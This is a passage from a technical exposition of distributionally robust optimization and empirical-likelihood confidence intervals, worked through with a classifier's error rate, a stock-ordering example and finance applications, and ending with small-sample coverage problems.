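| Mixture with the worst case | share replaced | $\max h-\mu$ | 0.90 | 0.022 |
| Mixture with the worst fifth | share replaced | tail average $-\,\mu$ | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Two-sided cap | $1-\eta\le L\le1/(1-\eta)$ | worst-half average $-\,\mu$ | 0.10 | 0.17 |

The first two slopes are per unit of $\sqrt\eta$ and the rest per unit of $\eta$.

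Every row reaches 12% at the same distribution, the one that makes errors 1.2 times as common. Because there are just two possible losses, the rules differ only in how they measure the size of that shift. The ninefold difference in the fourth column therefore does not mean that the classifier is nine times as fragile under one rule as under another. The slope also depends on the units used for a given measure. Many authors define total variation as the probability moved, without the factor of two, which turns the slope of 0.50 into 1.

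It makes sense to compare two models under the same rule, but the choice of rule can determine which model looks safer. Suppose forecasting model A has a loss of 0.05 on 95% of cases and 1.05 on the rest, while model B has a loss of 0 on half of cases and 0.2 on the other half. Both have an average loss of 0.1. Model A has a larger standard deviation (0.22 against 0.10), a larger range and a much larger maximum. But A looks safer under the capped ratio, where its slope is 0.05 and B's is 0.10.

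That conclusion holds only for small caps. Once the adversary has removed all the weight from the lowest-loss cases, it starts on the next lowest, so the capped worst case is the average loss over the worst $1/(1+\eta)$ of cases. At $\eta=2$, which lets any case become three times as common, A and B have the same worst-case loss, and at larger $\eta$ A is worse. In a sample of 1,000 cases with all losses different, the formula $\mu-\min h$ stops being exact once $\eta$ exceeds 1/999. For continuous losses, the formula is nearly useless as a guide to shifts of realistic size.

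### A decision that is robust under one set and fragile under another

For small radii, distributionally robust optimization amounts to minimizing $\mu+g(\eta)S$. It accepts a somewhat higher average loss in exchange for less spread, and the rule for which shifts are allowed determines which kind of spread it reduces.

Gotoh and colleagues illustrate this with a shop that buys stock at 2 per unit, sells it at 10, gets nothing for leftovers and pays a penalty of 4 for each unit of demand it can't meet. They simulate 100 demands, most from a distribution with mean 10 and about a tenth from one with mean 100. Minimizing the average cost over these demands means ordering 24 units. The robust order is 44 units with a half chi-square ball of radius 1.7, and 18 with a capped ratio and $\eta=0.45$.

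The large order of 44 protects against the occasional huge demand and its shortage penalties, which make up the long upper tail of the cost. The small order of 18 lengthens that tail. It also reduces the profit on the shop's best days, which brings the lowest costs closer to the average, and the capped slope depends only on that gap. Judged by the chi-square ball, the order of 18 has a higher worst-case cost than the ordinary order of 24, so "robust" optimization has made the shop more fragile. *Worst-case sensitivity* notes that the reverse is also true, since 44 is worse than 24 when judged by the capped ratio.

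Here too, reducing the chi-square sensitivity from 211 to 190 lowers expected profit from 13.2 to 10.3. Changing the contract may be better, since paying a fair price for the right to return unsold goods lowers the sensitivity of the 44-unit order from 186 to 178 without changing expected profit.

Conflicts this sharp are probably not typical. If the shortage penalty is zero, all the rules recommend ordering less. In a logistic regression on records of 299 heart-failure patients, seven different sets gave similar trade-offs between average loss and spread. Some of this agreement arises because the average of the worst tenth of cases can never exceed the mean by more than $3\sigma$ (the 10% classifier attains this limit), so reducing $\sigma$ also limits the tail. The known bound linking $\sigma$ to the capped slope loosens as the sample grows, which helps explain why the capped rule differs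 from the others.

### Shifts in chosen parts of the distribution

All the sets so far let the adversary reweight examples directly by their loss, which makes errors more common just because they are errors. Real shifts usually have some other cause. Suppose a fifth of the classifier's photographs are taken at night, with an error rate of 30%, and the rest in daytime, with an error rate of 5%. The overall error rate is still 10%. If only the share of night photographs can plausibly change, most of the distributions in the KL ball are irrelevant.

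*Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) builds sets of this kind. The analyst splits the joint distribution of the data into conditional distributions, picks the ones that might change, and adds a parameter $\theta$ to each, with $\theta=0$ giving the original distribution. For a binary variable, $\theta$ is a change in its log-odds, which may differ between groups. Everything else stays fixed, and the analyst doesn't have to model it. The changing distributions must belong to the exponential family, which is no restriction for categorical variables.

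To see how the average loss responds, let $W$ be 1 for a night photograph and 0 otherwise, with mean $p$. Changing the log-odds by $\theta$ multiplies the probability of each case by a factor proportional to $e^{\theta W}$. This is exponential tilting again, by $W$ instead of by the loss. Differentiating twice at zero gives two covariances:

$$E_\theta[h]\approx\mu+\theta\,\mathrm{cov}(h,W)+\tfrac12\theta^2\,\mathrm{cov}\big(h,(W-p)^2\big).$$

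For the photographs, the approximate error rate is $0.10+0.04\,\theta+0.012\,\theta^2$. At $\theta=0.5$, the share of night photographs rises from 20% to 29% and the formula gives an error rate of 12.3%, which agrees with the exact value. This shift has a KL divergence of 0.024, and the worst-case error rate over the full KL ball of that radius is about 17%. To first order, the ratio of the increase under this shift to the worst-case increase is the correlation between the loss and $W$, which is one third here.

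With several parameters, $\theta$ becomes a vector, and the two covariances become a gradient and a matrix of second derivatives. If a distribution depends on other variables, the analyst takes covariances within each level of those variables and averages them. The worst shift of bounded size then solves

$$\max_{\|\theta\|\le\lambda}\;\mu+a^\top\theta+\tfrac12\theta^\top B\,\theta.$$

This function can have several local peaks, which normally makes the global maximum hard to find. Maximizing a quadratic function under a single quadratic constraint, known as the trust-region problem, is an exception because fast exact algorithms exist for it.

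An alternative is to reweight the test cases by their exact likelihood ratios and search for the worst $\theta$ numerically. This avoids the quadratic approximation, but large shifts give a few cases huge weights. For a standard normal variable whose mean shifts by two standard deviations, with the variable itself as the loss, Thams and colleagues' formulas give a variance of $924/n$ for the reweighted estimate and $81/n$ for the quadratic one. The quadratic estimate is biased, however, and they bound the bias by the square of the shift's size times a term for how much the second-derivative covariances change over the course of the shift. In one of their simulations with a nonlinear system, the quadratic and reweighted estimates were both too low, which is the more dangerous error in a safety check.

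Their main experiment used a classifier that predicts gender from faces. To know the true accuracy after a shift, they generated the faces with a neural network that takes attributes such as age, baldness and lipstick as inputs, and let 31 parameters of the attribute distribution change, with $\lambda=2$. Averages over 100 simulated test sets were:

| | Quadratic method | Reweighting search |
|---|---|---|
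| True accuracy under the shift it found (91.2% originally) | 87.4% | 88.9% |
| Accuracy it predicted for that shift | 86.3% | 82.1% |
| Time per search | 0.01 s | 2.14 s |

The quadratic method found the more harmful shift in 96% of the runs. When both methods estimated accuracy under the shift the quadratic method had chosen, they did about equally well. So the quadratic method's advantage lies in its search for shifts. The reweighting search seems to pick shifts where its own estimate is badly wrong. One typical shift raised the frequency of baldness among older women from 4.7% to 10.9% and made lipstick less common among young women. It did more damage than any of 400 random shifts of the same size.

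A smaller example shows how much the worst case depends on the limits on $\theta$. Half of the simulated patients are sick, and doctors order a lab test for 73% of the sick and 27% of the healthy. A model predicts illness from whether the test was ordered and, if so, its result, with 75% accuracy. With no limits on testing rates, the worst-case accuracy is 16%, which occurs when doctors test every healthy patient and no sick ones. The worst-case accuracy is 50% if the log-odds of testing the sick can move by at most 1 relative to the healthy. It is 69% if the log-odds of testing can only rise or fall by the same amount for everyone, up to 1.05.

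Thams and colleagues suggest setting limits by showing each worst case to domain experts and tightening the set of allowed shifts if the shift is absurd. This removes absurd cases like the 16%, but it also makes it easy for a developer to keep tightening until the worst-case result looks acceptable. It would be safer to take the limits from an external source, such as the range of testing rates across hospitals.

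No later study seems to have tried the method on real deployment shifts. The nearest evidence concerns training, where some regression methods protect against shifts in specified directions. *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (2025) compares several of them on gene data. Anchor regression and DRIG performed best when test shifts stayed in the directions seen in training, but both did worse than ordinary least squares once some of the shift came from new directions. An evaluation restricted to specified shifts has the same limitation, since a low worst-case loss over those shifts doesn't show how the model would perform under a shift from a cause that the analyst left out.

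### Fixed marginals and unknown dependence

Sometimes the analyst knows each part of the system well but doesn't know how the parts move together. *Bounding Wrong-Way Risk in CVA Calculation* (Glasserman and Yang, 2018) studies a bank that holds contracts with a trading partner. If the partner defaults, the bank loses whatever the contracts are worth to it at that moment. The bank has one model for the contracts' value and another for default, but little evidence about wrong-way risk, which is the tendency for default to be likelier when the value is high. The paper holds the two separate (marginal) distributions fixed and lets only the dependence between them vary.

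In a toy version, a contract is worth 0 or 100 with equal probability and has a 2% chance of default. If value and default are independent, the expected loss is $0.02\times50=1$. If defaults happen only when the contract is worth 100, the expected loss is 2, which is the most any form of dependence can produce. With many simulated values and default times, the problem is to fill in a large table of joint probabilities, with fixed row and column totals, so as to maximize the expected loss. Both the totals and the expected loss are linear in the entries, so Glasserman and Yang (2015), in *Bounding Wrong-Way Risk in Measuring Counterparty Risk*, solve it as a linear program.

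The worst case can be far too pessimistic, so one method adds a penalty for departing from a baseline joint model. Varying the penalty gives the whole range between the baseline and the worst case. *Distributionally Robust XVA via Wasserstein Distance* (2019) reports that the size of the penalty was left open. The same question arises when the allowed shifts form a ball, because its radius must also be chosen.

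A local sensitivity also exists when a shift can change only the dependence between value and default, not the distribution of either. With independence as the baseline and KL divergence as the measure, the change in expected loss depends only on the part of the loss left after subtracting what each variable explains alone. In the toy example, that part has a standard deviation of 7.0, against 9.9 for the whole loss. At a radius of 0.005, the worst change in dependence raises the expected loss from 1 to 1.67. The full KL ball allows an expected loss of 2.15, which is more than any dependence could produce, because it also includes shifts that make default more common.

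The same calculation applies to a model with a backup. If the classifier fails on 10% of cases and a second model fails on 5%, both fail on 0.5% of cases if their errors are independent, and on anything up to 5% if they aren't. Testing each model separately can't narrow that range.

### Separating the posterior from the likelihood

A Bayesian model has two parts that can be wrong. The likelihood is the distribution of outcomes for given parameter values, and the posterior describes what the analyst believes about those values after seeing the data. *Posterior and Likelihood Sensitivity in Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization* gives each part its own ball, with radius $\eta_1$ for the posterior and $\eta_2$ for the likelihood at every parameter value. For KL divergence, the worst-case average loss is approximately

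$$\mu+\sqrt{2\eta_1}\;\mathrm{sd}\big(\text{mean loss given the parameter}\big)+\sqrt{2\eta_2}\;E\big[\text{sd of loss given the parameter}\big].$$

The interaction between the two disappears at this order, so the effects simply add.

The formula also works for a population made up of groups, with the group in place of the parameter. For the photographs, the group error rates of 30% and 5% have a standard deviation of 0.10, and the average standard deviation within groups is 0.27. With both radii at 0.005, a change in the mix of day and night adds 1.0 percentage point to the error rate and changes within the two groups add 2.7, so most of this classifier's sensitivity comes from changes within the groups. *Decision-Focused Evaluation of Worst-Case Distribution Shift* (2024) similarly sets one limit on shift within each group of candidates and another on shift across groups, for decisions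 about who receives a scarce resource.

In the Bayesian case, posterior sensitivity goes to zero as the analyst learns the parameters from more data, but likelihood sensitivity generally doesn't, because a model can be wrong even when its parameters are known exactly. The paper's example is a seller who sets a price $p$ when demand is normal with mean $a+bp$ and standard deviation 3, and who is unsure of $a$ and $b$. At a price of 5, which maximizes expected revenue, the posterior sensitivity is about 89 and the likelihood sensitivity about 21. Enough data to cut the posterior variances to a quarter would halve the posterior sensitivity, but the likelihood sensitivity would still be about 21 even if $a$ and $b$ were known exactly.

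## From sensitivity to a confidence interval for a fixed model

So far the ball has been centred on $P_0$, which we do not observe. To get a confidence interval, we centre it on the empirical distribution $\hat P_n$ and shrink the radius in proportion to $1/n$. The interval runs from the lowest to the highest average loss over distributions in this ball.

The sensitivity formula gives the size of the radius. Around $\hat P_n$, the worst and best average losses are approximately $\hat\mu\pm\hat\sigma\sqrt{2\eta}$, where $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the losses in the sample. With $\eta=3.84/(2n)$ this becomes

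$$\hat\mu\pm\hat\sigma\sqrt{\frac{3.84}{n}}=\hat\mu\pm1.96\,\frac{\hat\sigma}{\sqrt n},$$

because 3.84 is the square of 1.96. To first order, then, the ball reproduces the ordinary 95% interval. For the 1,000 cases in the running example the radius is 0.00192.

This is enough to establish coverage in large samples. Lam (2016), in *Recovering Best Statistical Guarantees via the Empirical Divergence-based Distributionally Robust Optimization*, proves that for bounded losses the endpoints of the exact and ordinary intervals differ by order $1/n$. Their widths are of order $1/\sqrt n$, so the difference becomes negligible as $n$ grows, and coverage follows from the central limit theorem. A separate argument, based on likelihood, gives the same radius without the sensitivity formula and also explains where the exact interval differs from the ordinary one.

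### The likelihood of a set of weights

Suppose the observed cases came from a distribution that gives case $i$ probability $w_i$, with these weights adding up to 1. The chance of drawing this particular sample would then be the product $w_1w_2\cdots w_n$, which is called the likelihood of the weights. It is largest when every weight is $1/n$. A distribution that also gives some probability to unobserved cases has less left for the observed ones, so its likelihood is below this maximum. The empirical distribution is therefore the maximum likelihood estimate of $P_0$.

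Owen (1988), in *Empirical Likelihood Ratio Confidence Intervals for a Single Functional*, built confidence intervals on this idea, which statisticians now call empirical likelihood. Dividing the likelihood of the weights by its maximum gives the ratio $\prod nw_i$, which lies between 0 and 1. Many different sets of weights produce the same average loss $m$, so the method takes the most likely of them:

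$$R(m)=\max\Big\{\prod_{i=1}^n nw_i\;:\;\sum_i w_ih_i=m,\;\sum_i w_i=1,\;w_i\ge0\Big\}.$$

This is the profile likelihood ratio. In the running example, where the observed error rate is 10%, $R$ is 0.59 at an error rate of 11% and 0.14 at 12%. Reweighting the sample to have an 11% error rate therefore reduces the likelihood by at least 41%, and reweighting it to 12% reduces the likelihood by at least 86%.

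To turn these ratios into an interval, we need to know how small $R$ typically is at the true mean. Owen's theorem is that if the cases are independent and the loss has a finite, non-zero variance, then

$$-2\log R(\mu)\to\chi^2_1\quad\text{in distribution as }n\to\infty.$$

The square of a standard normal variable follows the chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, $\chi^2_1$, and is below 3.84 with probability 95%. The values of $m$ with $-2\log R(m)\le3.84$ therefore form a 95% confidence interval in large samples. Equivalently, the interval contains every average loss that some reweighting can produce while keeping at least 14.7% of the maximum likelihood. Wilks proved the corresponding theorem for parametric families in 1938, and Owen's version doesn't assume a parametric family.

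The proof also shows why the limit is a squared normal variable. Lagrange multipliers give the most likely weights with average $\mu$ as

$$w_i=\frac1n\cdot\frac{1}{1+\lambda(h_i-\mu)},$$

where $\lambda$ takes whatever value makes the weighted average equal $\mu$. In a large sample $\lambda$ is close to $(\hat\mu-\mu)/\hat\sigma^2$. Substituting the weights into $R$ and expanding the logarithm to second order gives

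$$-2\log R(\mu)=2\sum_i\log\big(1+\lambda(h_i-\mu)\big)\approx\frac{n(\hat\mu-\mu)^2}{\hat\sigma^2}.$$

The right-hand side is the square of the difference between the estimate and the true value, with the difference measured in standard errors. By the central limit theorem, this difference is approximately standard normal.

The expansion is valid only if $\lambda(h_i-\mu)$ is small even for the largest loss in the sample. A finite variance guarantees this, because the largest of $n$ losses then grows more slowly than $\sqrt n$, while $\lambda$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$.

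### From the likelihood to the ball

Taking logarithms turns the likelihood condition into a limit on divergence. If $-2\log R(m)\le3.84$, then some set of weights with average $m$ satisfies

$$-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log(nw_i)\le\frac{3.84}{2n}.$$

The left-hand side is the KL divergence $D(\hat P_n\,\|\,Q)$, where $Q$ is the reweighted sample. So the weights whose likelihood is at least 14.7% of the maximum are exactly those in the KL ball of radius $3.84/(2n)$ around $\hat P_n$.

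The last step is to check that the averages in this ball have no gaps. The set of permitted weights is convex and the average loss is linear in the weights, so every value between the lowest average and the highest is also the average for some permitted weights. It follows that

$$-2\log R(\mu)\le3.84\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad\min_{Q}E_Q[h]\;\le\;\mu\;\le\;\max_{Q}E_Q[h],$$

with the minimum and maximum taken over the ball. By Owen's theorem the probability of the statement on the left tends to 95%, so the same is true of the statement on the right. Lam describes this equivalence as a duality between empirical likelihood and distributionally robust optimization.

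The KL divergence here runs in the opposite direction from the one in Lam's 2013 sensitivity problem. Lam's problem limits $D(Q\,\|\,P_0)$, which averages the log ratio under the new distribution, while the likelihood leads to an average under the old one. The two nearly agree for small shifts, so they have the same first-order term. In the likelihood version, every observed case must keep some weight, because a weight of zero would make the log ratio infinite.

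The reversed divergence also penalizes adding rare, very large losses much less. Mixing a share $\epsilon$ of them into $P_0$ gives a divergence of at most $-\log(1-\epsilon)$, or about $\epsilon$, no matter how large they are. The worst case around $P_0$ would therefore be infinite for any loss without an upper limit, even one with a light tail, but the worst case around $\hat P_n$ is always finite because only observed losses can receive weight. This is why Owen's theorem can cover the repair bills discussed earlier, whose variance is finite but whose KL worst case around $P_0$ is infinite.

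### Computing the interval

Finding the highest average loss in the ball looks like a problem with $n$ unknown weights, but the solution has only one real unknown. The best weights have the form

$$w_i=\frac{\lambda}{n\,(c-h_i)},$$

where $c$ is some number above the largest observed loss. Cases with higher losses are closer to $c$, so they get more weight. The weights must add up to 1, which determines $\lambda$ once $c$ is known:

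$$\frac1\lambda=\frac1n\sum_i\frac{1}{c-h_i}.$$

That leaves $c$, which has to put the weights on the edge of the ball:

$$\frac1n\sum_i\log(c-h_i)+\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_i\frac1{c-h_i}\Big)=\eta.$$

Unless all the losses are equal, the left-hand side falls steadily from infinity to zero as $c$ increases from the largest loss, so there is exactly one solution. The whole algorithm is:

1. Run the model on the $n$ test cases, record the losses, and set $\eta=3.84/(2n)$.
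2. Find $c$ by bisection, and calculate $\lambda$ from it.
3. The upper end of the interval is $c-\lambda$.
4. Change the sign of every loss, repeat steps 2 and 3, and change the sign of the answer to get the lower end.

Each step of the bisection needs one pass through the losses, so even a million test cases take very little time.

The same solution comes out of the dual problem, which Lam takes from earlier work by Ben-Tal and colleagues. In the present notation it is

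$$\max_Q E_Q[h]=\min_{\lambda>0,\;c>\max h}\Big\{c-\lambda+\lambda\eta-\frac\lambda n\sum_i\log\frac{c-h_i}{\lambda}\Big\}.$$

The dual is convex and has two variables regardless of the sample size. Any permitted pair of values gives an upper bound on the true maximum, so stopping the search early can only make the interval too wide. In the running example, the rough guess $c=6$ and $\lambda=5.88$ gives an upper end of 11.97%, compared with the exact value of 11.96%.

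For an error rate there is an even shorter route. Lam proves that cases with the same value can share their weight equally without changing either end of the interval. The 1,000 weights then reduce to a single unknown, the error rate $p$ after reweighting, and the edge of the ball is where

$$0.1\log\frac{0.1}{p}+0.9\log\frac{0.9}{1-p}=0.00192.$$

This equation has two solutions, 8.24% and 11.96%. The empirical likelihood interval is therefore about 8.2% to 12.0%, compared with 8.1% to 11.9% for the ordinary interval. At the upper end, each error has a weight of 0.001196 and each correct answer a weight of 0.000978. The difference of 0.1 percentage points between the intervals hardly matters in a sample of this size, but it would be larger in a smaller sample or with rarer errors.

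### Why the ball need not contain the true distribution

A simpler justification for intervals of this kind doesn't apply here. Suppose the ball is large enough to contain $P_0$ with probability 95%. Whenever it contains $P_0$, $\mu$ must lie between the lowest and highest averages in the ball, so the interval has at least 95% coverage.

That argument requires a much larger ball. If a case can take $k$ different values, its distribution has $k-1$ free probabilities, so the constant must be the 95% point of a chi-square distribution with $k-1$ degrees of freedom instead of 3.84. This point is 9.49 for five values and 30.1 for twenty. With 3.84, the ball contains $P_0$ in about 57% of large samples for five values and about 8% for ten.

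For continuous data, the ball around the empirical distribution never contains $P_0$. A continuous distribution gives zero probability to each observed case, so the divergence of the empirical distribution from it is infinite (Balsubramani, 2026, *An information identity reveals the geometry of deviation events*), and no finite radius is large enough. One alternative is to centre the ball on a smooth estimate of the density, but choosing how much to smooth and estimating a divergence between densities are both difficult. Reweighting the observed cases avoids these problems.

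The smaller ball still gives the right coverage because the interval contains $\mu$ whenever any distribution in the ball has an average loss of $\mu$. That distribution can differ from $P_0$ in the share of photographs taken at night, or even in which photographs can occur, as long as it has the same error rate. The single degree of freedom corresponds to the one number the analyst wants to estimate.

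Whether the ball contains the true distribution can depend on how we describe the data, even though the interval for the error rate does not. If we describe each case in the running example only as "right" or "wrong", then $k=2$, and the ball contains the true distribution in about 95% of samples. But if we describe each case as a photograph with continuous pixel values, the ball never contains the true distribution.

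Lam compared the two radii in a simulation. The loss was for a shop that orders 30 units and then faces random demand. Demand followed an exponential distribution with a mean of 20, rounded to a grid of 5, 10, 15 or 20 values and capped at 50. For each grid, Lam drew 1,000 samples of 30 demands and counted how often the nominal 95% interval contained the true average loss. With the radius that covers the whole distribution, coverage was 99.6% for five values and 100% for the finer grids. With the radius based on one degree of freedom, coverage ranged from 94.1% to 95.4%, about as good as the ordinary interval's.

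The first-order formula predicts this overcoverage quite well. A constant of 9.49 gives an interval that extends $\sqrt{9.49}=3.08$ standard errors on either side, and a normal variable falls within 3.08 standard deviations of its mean 99.8% of the time. With twenty values, the interval extends 5.5 standard errors on either side, nearly three times as wide as necessary. A finer grid would widen the interval further, although the average loss would be no harder to estimate.

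Lam repeated the experiment without rounding the demand, so that the ball had no chance of containing $P_0$. With one degree of freedom and 50 observed demands, coverage was 94.5%. (It was somewhat lower in smaller samples.)

The larger ball gives a wider interval, but its guarantee holds for every loss function at once. An analyst with one fixed model and one loss doesn't need that, but using the same data to choose among many models requires some protection of this kind, and so a radius larger than $3.84/(2n)$.

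### Other divergences

The argument from sensitivity works for any smooth phi-divergence. The worst-case sensitivity is $\sigma\sqrt{2/\phi''(1)}$, so setting the radius to

$$\eta=\phi''(1)\,\frac{3.84}{2n}$$

makes $\phi''(1)$ cancel and again gives $1.96\,\sigma/\sqrt n$. Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong (2016), in *Statistics of Robust Optimization*, prove that the resulting interval has exact 95% coverage in the limit, for any convex $\phi$ that is three times differentiable near 1. The loss needs only a finite variance.

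Only the behaviour of $\phi$ near 1 matters because, at a radius of order $1/n$, the typical likelihood ratio differs from 1 by about $1/\sqrt n$. Near 1, $\phi$ is almost a parabola. The proof sandwiches the ball between a slightly smaller set and a slightly larger one, for which the worst case is easy to calculate, and then shows that the two worst-case values converge.

Total variation is not covered, because $|t-1|$ has a corner at 1. Its sensitivity is half the range of the loss instead of a multiple of $\sigma$. To get an interval of the right width, the analyst would have to estimate both $\sigma$ and the range and choose a different radius for each loss function.

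Sets defined by moments have a more basic problem. Kuhn and colleagues point out that many distributions share the same mean and covariance, so knowing both exactly would not identify the true distribution. The worst-case average loss over these distributions generally stays above the true average loss, however much data there is. By contrast, both ends of a divergence-ball interval converge to $\mu$.

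Smooth divergences do give slightly different intervals in finite samples, and the next term in the expansion shows how. The Cressie–Read family includes most of the usual choices:

$$\phi_k(t)=\frac{t^k-kt+k-1}{k(k-1)}.$$

Here $k=2$ is half chi-square, and the limits as $k$ approaches 1 and 0 are KL divergence and its reversed version. Every member has $\phi''(1)=1$, so they all use the same radius. Carrying the earlier expansion one step further, with $\hat\kappa_3$ for the third cumulant of the losses in the sample, gives the two ends as

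$$\hat\mu\pm1.96\,\frac{\hat\sigma}{\sqrt n}+(2-k)\,\frac{3.84}{6n}\,\frac{\hat\kappa_3}{\hat\sigma^2}.$$

The last term has the same sign at both ends, so it moves the interval without changing its width. When the losses are skewed to the right, a smaller $k$ moves the interval further up:

| Divergence | $k$ | 95% interval for 100 errors in 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Half chi-square | 2 | 8.14% to 11.86% |
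| KL, $D(Q\,\Vert\,\hat P_n)$ | 1 | 8.19% to 11.91% |
| Reversed KL, $D(\hat P_n\,\Vert\,Q)$ (empirical likelihood) | 0 | 8.24% to 11.96% |
| Reversed half chi-square | −1 | 8.29% to 12.02% |

The chi-square ball gives exactly the ordinary interval if no weight has to fall to zero. For an error rate, the last row is the Wilson score interval. The divergence with $k=-1$ is then $(p-\hat p)^2/\big(2p(1-p)\big)$, where $\hat p$ is the observed rate. Limiting it to $3.84/(2n)$ keeps $p$ within 1.96 standard errors of $\hat p$, with the standard error calculated at $p$ instead of at $\hat p$, which is Wilson's rule.

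With 1,000 cases, the choice of divergence moves the interval by at most 0.16 percentage points, far less than its width of 3.7 points, so it makes sense to choose based on convenience. Duchi and colleagues used a chi-square ball in their simulations because it was easier to compute.

### Several metrics, and metrics that are not averages

An analyst often wants results for several metrics to hold at the same time. Duchi and colleagues show that a single ball is enough if the chi-square constant has one degree of freedom per metric. The constant is 3.84 for one metric, 5.99 for two, 7.81 for three, and 18.3 for ten. With this constant, the averages possible within the ball form a region that contains all the true averages at once in 95% of large samples.

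Strictly, the number of degrees of freedom is the rank of the metrics' covariance matrix, so a metric that follows from the others doesn't count. Suppose the classifier raises alarms, and its 100 errors consist of 40 missed targets and 60 false alarms. The miss rate, the false-alarm rate and the total error rate are three metrics, but the third is the sum of the other two, so the constant is 5.99. The three intervals are:

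| Metric | Observed | Simultaneous 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Misses, as a share of all cases | 4% | 2.7% to 5.7% |
| False alarms, as a share of all cases | 6% | 4.3% to 8.0% |
| All errors | 10% | 7.8% to 12.5% |

The interval for all errors is about 25% wider than the interval for that metric alone, but the guarantee also applies to every weighted combination of misses and false alarms. If a hospital later decides to count a miss five times as heavily as a false alarm, the analyst can compute an interval for the average weighted error from the same ball.

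If the analyst needs only a few separate intervals, the ball makes them wider than necessary. The standard alternative is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% error probability equally among the intervals. For two metrics, each interval extends 2.24 standard errors on either side of the estimate with Bonferroni and 2.45 with the ball. For ten unrelated metrics, the figures are 2.81 and 4.28.

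Empirical likelihood also works for many metrics that aren't averages. Owen's 1988 paper covers quantiles, such as a median waiting time, and other quantities that change smoothly with the distribution. The interval still runs from the lowest to the highest value of the metric over the ball. Duchi and colleagues extend this to the other smooth divergences and to a wider class of metrics. A single metric still has one degree of freedom, even if its formula is complicated.

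Precision is a simple example. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 cases set off an alarm, and 80 of those alarms are genuine. To change the precision at the least cost in likelihood, the weights should shift only between genuine and false alarms, leaving the total weight of the other 900 cases alone. The precision $r$ at the ends of the interval therefore solves

$$2\times100\left(0.8\log\frac{0.8}{r}+0.2\log\frac{0.2}{1-r}\right)=3.84,$$

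which gives 71.5% and 87.0%. The influence function gives a standard error of 4 percentage points, and hence a symmetric interval from 72.2% to 87.8%. Here too the empirical likelihood interval extends further in the direction of 50%, where a proportion is more variable.

### What the method adds to the ordinary interval

The practical difference is small for an average loss over a large test set, but it is easier to see when errors are rare. With 2 errors in 100 cases, the ordinary interval runs from −0.7% to 4.7%, although an error rate can't be negative. The empirical likelihood interval runs from 0.3% to 6.0%. Each of its ends is an average of the observed losses with positive weights, so neither can fall outside their range.

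This property can be a disadvantage because the observed range can be much narrower than the true one. For example, the model with no errors in 20 cases still gets an interval of zero width. Owen's theorem gives no guarantee for any particular small sample.

The asymmetry is also statistically justified. With 1,000 cases, the standard error would be 1.03 percentage points if the true error rate were 12%, and 0.86 if it were 8%. An observed rate of 10% is therefore more compatible with a true rate two points higher than with one two points lower, but the ordinary interval uses a standard error of 0.95 in both directions. The same applies to other losses with a long right tail, because a sample can easily miss the rare large losses that raise the true average. *Empirical Likelihood Ratio Confidence Regions* (Owen, 1990) shows with a higher-order expansion that skewness harms empirical likelihood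 intervals less than it harms intervals based on Student's $t$.

The method also does not need a separate estimate of the variance. The radius depends only on $n$ and the confidence level, and the width of the interval adjusts to the spread of the losses. This saves almost no work for a plain average, since $\hat\sigma$ takes one line of code. It is more useful for metrics like precision, because it requires only the metric itself and not the influence function that the ordinary method uses.

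Sometimes only the upper end of the interval matters, for example when a regulator wants assurance that an error rate is below some limit. Duchi and colleagues show that the constant for a one-sided 95% bound is 2.71, the square of 1.645. In the running example, this gives an upper bound of 11.6%.

The automatic adjustment to the variance relies on independence, because the ball responds to the spread of the individual losses but not to correlations between them. For a dependent sequence of data, Duchi and colleagues derive the actual coverage, which is the probability that a $\chi^2_1$ variable is below 3.84 times the ratio of the average's variance under independence to its true variance.

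In the earlier example of ten scans from each of 100 patients, the true variance is ten times what it would be under independence, so the cutoff falls to 0.384 and the nominal 95% interval covers the true error rate only about 46% of the time. Reweighting patients instead of scans fixes this. Each patient's average loss then counts as one observation, so $n$ is 100, the radius is 0.0192, and the interval runs from 5.1% to 16.9%.

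## Accuracy of the intervals in small samples

Owen's large-sample theorem doesn't give the sample size needed for coverage to be within, say, one percentage point of 95%, because that size depends on the distribution of the loss.

Lam's simulation of the shop with continuous demand shows how coverage changes with the sample size. Each figure comes from 1,000 simulated samples and a nominal 95% interval:

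| Observed demands | Divergence interval | Normal interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 91.9% | 96.1% |
| 30 | 92.8% | 96.4% |
| 50 | 94.5% | 94.3% |
| 80 | 94.4% | 96.4% |

With 1,000 repetitions, each figure has a margin of error of between one and two percentage points. The divergence interval's coverage is therefore too low at 20 and 30 demands, but compatible with 95% at 50 and 80. The normal interval looks better in the smallest samples, but the higher-order theory below gives reason to doubt this.

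### Losses missing from the sample

A divergence interval can't extend beyond the range of the observed losses, so if all the losses fall on the same side of the true mean, the interval misses the mean at any radius. *Empirical likelihood on the full parameter space* (2013) treats this restriction as a fundamental cause of the method's persistent undercoverage.

If a loss is distributed symmetrically around its mean, ten observations all fall on the same side of the mean in only one of 512 samples on average. This is more common with skewed losses. A classifier with a true error rate of 10% makes no errors in 12.2% of samples of 20 cases, so no choice of radius can raise the coverage above 87.8%. With the usual radius, the interval contains 10% if the sample has between one and five errors, which gives a coverage of 86.7%. The ordinary interval's coverage is about as poor, at 87.6%. The Wilson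 interval contains the true rate 95.7% of the time, because it has a positive width even when there are no errors.

Now suppose that a classifier makes no errors in 100 cases. The 95% interval is the single point 0%, just as it was for the model with no errors in 20 cases. The binomial distribution gives a very different answer. A classifier with error rate $p$ gets all 100 cases right with probability $(1-p)^{100}$, which falls to 5% at

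$$p=1-0.05^{1/100}\approx2.95\%.$$

The exact one-sided 95% upper limit is therefore about 3%. The exact two-sided interval, known as the Clopper–Pearson interval, allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side and extends to 3.6%. A classifier with a true error rate of 2% would have a 13% chance of producing this perfect record, yet the divergence interval excludes 2%.

Because the analyst knows that errors are possible, they can add "error" as a second outcome even though the sample contains none. The likelihood condition becomes $-200\log(1-p)\le3.84$, which gives an upper limit of 1.9%. This limit is better than zero but still too low, because the chi-square cut-off is inaccurate when the error count is so small.

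The expected number of errors, $n\mu$, matters more than the number of cases, $n$. The probability of seeing no errors is about $e^{-n\mu}$, which is below 5% only if $n\mu$ is greater than 3. For a classifier with a 1% error rate, that takes 300 cases. With 100 cases, 37% of samples contain no errors, so coverage can't exceed 63%.

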